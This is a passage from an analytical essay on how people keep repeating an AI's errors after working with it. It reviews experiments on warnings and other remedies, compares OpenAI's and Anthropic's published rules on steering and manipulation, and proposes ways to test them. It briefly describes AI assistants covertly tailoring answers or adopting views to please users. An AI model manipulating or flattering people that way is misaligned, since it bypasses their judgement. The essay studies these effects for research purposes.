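| 2 | Nothing | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

Experiment 1 compared three groups: two read different descriptions of the same accuracy, and the third read nothing. Over the whole task, the groups made different numbers of errors (F(2, 172) = 3.82, p = 0.024). The effect was small (partial η² = 0.043), with the information explaining about 4 per cent of the variation in errors after setting aside other factors. The only significant gap between groups was in the second half of the aided phase, when the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group that read nothing. In the unaided phase, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.129).

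Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups never differed significantly from each other. The conclusion is based on only the "20% wrong" group differing significantly from the uninformed group, which is weak evidence for the same reason as in Agudo and Matute's study of political and dating decisions. Knowing the error rate was also not enough to protect people, since the uninformed group copied the most errors even though it estimated the rate most accurately afterwards (22 per cent, when the true figure was 17).

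The warning in Experiment 2 said that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations, but it gave no figures. People who read it made fewer errors over the whole task than those who did not (F(1, 194) = 7.95, p = 0.005, partial η² = 0.039), and the difference was about as large after the AI was removed as while it was present.

Experiment 3 used the same warning and added an unassisted group that never had the AI's help. The groups differed significantly (F(2, 237) = 20.1, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.145), and the differences changed during the task (F(4, 474) = 7.1, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.057). The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. In the unaided phase, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the unassisted group (t(240) = 4.17, p = 0.001), but the warned group did not (t(240) = 2.08, p = 0.485).

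Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced copying in later decisions. But the p-value of 0.485 is so high partly because it is corrected for all 36 possible comparisons between three groups in three blocks of trials. Without that correction it would be about 0.04, so the test gives little reason to think the warned group had escaped the AI's influence. The warned and unwarned groups also did not differ significantly from each other in the unaided phase.

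Based on the published averages, the warning reduced unaided errors by 14 percentage points in Experiment 2 (95 per cent interval about 5 to 23) and by 9 points in Experiment 3 (about 0 to 18). Pooling the two gives a reduction of about 12 points (5 to 18), so the warning probably does reduce carry-over in this task. In Experiment 3, the warning halved carry-over, from 18 points above the unassisted group's error rate to 9. The interval for the remaining 9 points is roughly 2 to 16, so the warning probably did not eliminate carry-over.

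The warning also had no detectable effect on the half-and-half samples, which the AI had never classified. In Experiment 2, warned people classified 59 per cent of them in the AI's direction, and unwarned people 66 per cent (p = 0.276). This result is compatible with the warning changing that share by anything from a 4-point rise to an 18-point fall, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for new kinds of case. In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI also leaned towards its answer more than those who had not. The three groups differed significantly (F(2, 237) = 11.87, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.091).

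A warning can also put people off good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias. In Experiment 1, the groups made similar numbers of errors on the samples the AI got right, but the task was so easy that nobody needed its help. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments in which people who knew about an AI's limitations still followed its wrong recommendations, and in the writing-assistant experiments a warning failed to reduce the shift in opinions.

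### Remedies before, during and after use

Researchers have tested several other remedies, but often without checking whether people later repeated the AI's errors.

| Remedy | When it acts | Main result | Did researchers measure later unaided choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Before | Probably fewer copied errors | Yes, within minutes (Vicente and Matute) |
| Unaided practice | Before | No fewer errors with the AI on | No, people who practised first finished with the AI |
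| Own answer first | During | Radiologists rarely changed their answers | No (Fogliato and colleagues) |
| Explanation without a recommendation | During | People learned facts about nutrition | Yes, but the AI was never wrong (Gajos and Mamykina) |
| Feedback on each case | During | More correct diagnoses on one type of case | Yes, but only their accuracy (Cabitza and Vicente) |
| Unaided checks | After | No significant fall in copied errors over ten samples | Yes, but with no feedback on the answers |
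| Debriefing | After | Opinions stayed shifted | Opinions only (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) |

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's should prevent the habit of not inspecting cases. It is less likely to prevent a learned bias, because they still see the AI's answer afterwards. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their first answers still became more biased.

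If an AI system gives an explanation without a recommendation, people have no suggested answer to copy, though they could still learn a wrong rule from a wrong explanation. Adding explanations to recommendations is a different remedy, and its results have been mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together.

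Feedback is promising in theory because it tells people which of the AI's suggestions to unlearn. But it may not be enough, since the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* kept a mistaken view despite seeing the outcomes. Feedback may also come too late to help. For example, a clinic may not know for months whether a child's kidney was obstructed.

Having people work without the AI and comparing their answers with its hidden suggestions can reveal carry-over, but the tissue-sample results suggest that working alone does not quickly remove it. An employer could combine these checks with a more specific debriefing that shows a clinician the grainy images she misread and explains why they were normal, instead of telling her that the AI was biased.

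Another option is to let people see the AI fail early. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which a bad first impression made people less willing to follow an AI. But people may then avoid an AI that would have helped them.

### Rules for the assistant

Developers can also try to change how the AI itself influences people. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the current version, dated 29 October 2026, was reorganised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

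Some of the rules concern steering. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one just because it expects the person to like it. When it compares job offers, it may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. In a political example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has described themselves as a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

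OpenAI (2025) had already promised not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version of the Model Spec leaves these "red line" principles unchanged. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

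Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude, which the company announced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). The full text, *Claude's Constitution*, defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or create a false impression through selective emphasis. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic says Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects them to be upset on finding out.

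Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to favour "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". Its stated reason is that one model talking to a great many people could make their opinions more alike. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. Companies that build products on Claude can switch off some defaults, including balanced treatment of controversial subjects, for purposes such as debate practice.

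### Which rules can researchers test?

Researchers can test some of these rules without human participants. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected responses from 16 models and used language models to judge whether the responses complied. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, since superseded, averaged 79 per cent compliance but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The same approach would suit OpenAI's rule against covert tailoring. An investigator could ask a model the same question with and without a record of the user's politics and compare the answers. This would test the model's answers but not their effect on readers.

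For rules about effects on people, the earlier designs are more useful:

| Aim | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen people's ability to choose | Withdrawal test that measures discrimination and copied errors separately | Some users reasonably don't want to learn the task |
| Avoid steering people towards the assistant's view | Randomly assign opposite preferences to the assistant and compare later unaided choices | Measures the effect of an assigned preference, not how often the ordinary assistant steers |
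| Keep people's trust in line with the AI's reliability | Randomly assign a more or less accurate AI and compare how often people follow it | Users may need many cases to notice the difference |
| Avoid manipulation | After the task, tell a random half how the assistant influenced them, then let everyone revise their choices | Whether influence bypasses reason is partly a moral question |

The test for manipulation applies Anthropic's rule of thumb to the user. If many people object or change their minds after learning how the assistant influenced them, that suggests manipulation. Few objections don't rule it out, since people often stand by a choice they have already made.

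An assistant could follow all these rules and still cause carry-over. The AI in the tissue-sample experiments caused it with labels alone, and Claude Code kept choosing the same methods even when nobody had given it a side to argue. Rules against manipulation address persuasion better than the effect of repeating the same honest mistake to everyone. To reduce that effect, developers would have to find the mistakes or have the assistant offer several defensible options instead of one.

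### What conversation logs can and can't show

Developers also have records of how people use their products, a source of evidence that most researchers lack. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, which includes an AI distorting someone's view of reality.

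The researchers estimate that only about one conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but that would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and such signs were associated with a higher risk of disempowerment. Signs that harm had actually occurred were less common than the potential for it. Software development and similar technical subjects made up about 40 per cent of conversations but carried minimal risk.

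These figures can help researchers decide where to look for harm, but they cannot measure carry-over. A log ends when the conversation does, so it doesn't record a decision the person makes alone the following week. Some people come back and describe what they decided, but they may differ from those who don't return. There is also no control group, so researchers can't tell whether someone who leaves a job after discussing it with Claude would have left anyway.

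Carry-over could even be most common in the study's low-risk subjects. A programmer who accepts similar suggestions every day may pick up the AI's habits, good or bad, without any single conversation looking harmful. To test this, a developer could ask volunteers for permission to randomly vary the suggestions they receive, then give them a task to do without the AI a week later. The developer could then compare each person's work on that task with the logged suggestions to see what had stayed with them.

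### When carry-over is worth keeping

If an AI is usually right, some carry-over from it is useful, as it is from a teacher, and a remedy that removed all of it could leave people worse at their work. The novices in *Tool and Trainer?* were slightly better calibrated after working with an AI, and the fall in invasive scans at Rickard's clinic may have been good for the children.

Suppose a clinician working alone is right for 75 per cent of patients, and an AI is right for 90 per cent. After months with the AI, she gives the answer it would have given in a random 20 per cent of cases and uses her own judgement in the rest. Out of every 100 patients, she now gets 4.5 more right among the 90 the AI would get right, and 1.5 more wrong among the other ten. Her accuracy rises from 75 to 78 per cent. A remedy that halved the carry-over of right and wrong answers alike would reduce her accuracy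 to 76.5 per cent. Carry-over does more good than harm here unless the errors it adds are, on average, at least three times as harmful as the ones it prevents.

A better remedy would remove the errors people picked up from the AI and keep the rest of what they learned from it. Feedback and a specific debriefing could do this, because both show people where the AI was wrong. A general warning doesn't show them this, so it could discourage them from learning from the AI at all. Trials of remedies should therefore report how accurate people are later without the AI, both on cases the AI would get right and on cases it would get wrong.

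The balance also depends on the person's job. If the same clinician supervises the AI instead of making the diagnosis herself, carry-over helps by making her less likely to overrule the AI when it is right. But she also catches fewer of its mistakes: six of the ten it makes in every 100 patients, down from 7.5.
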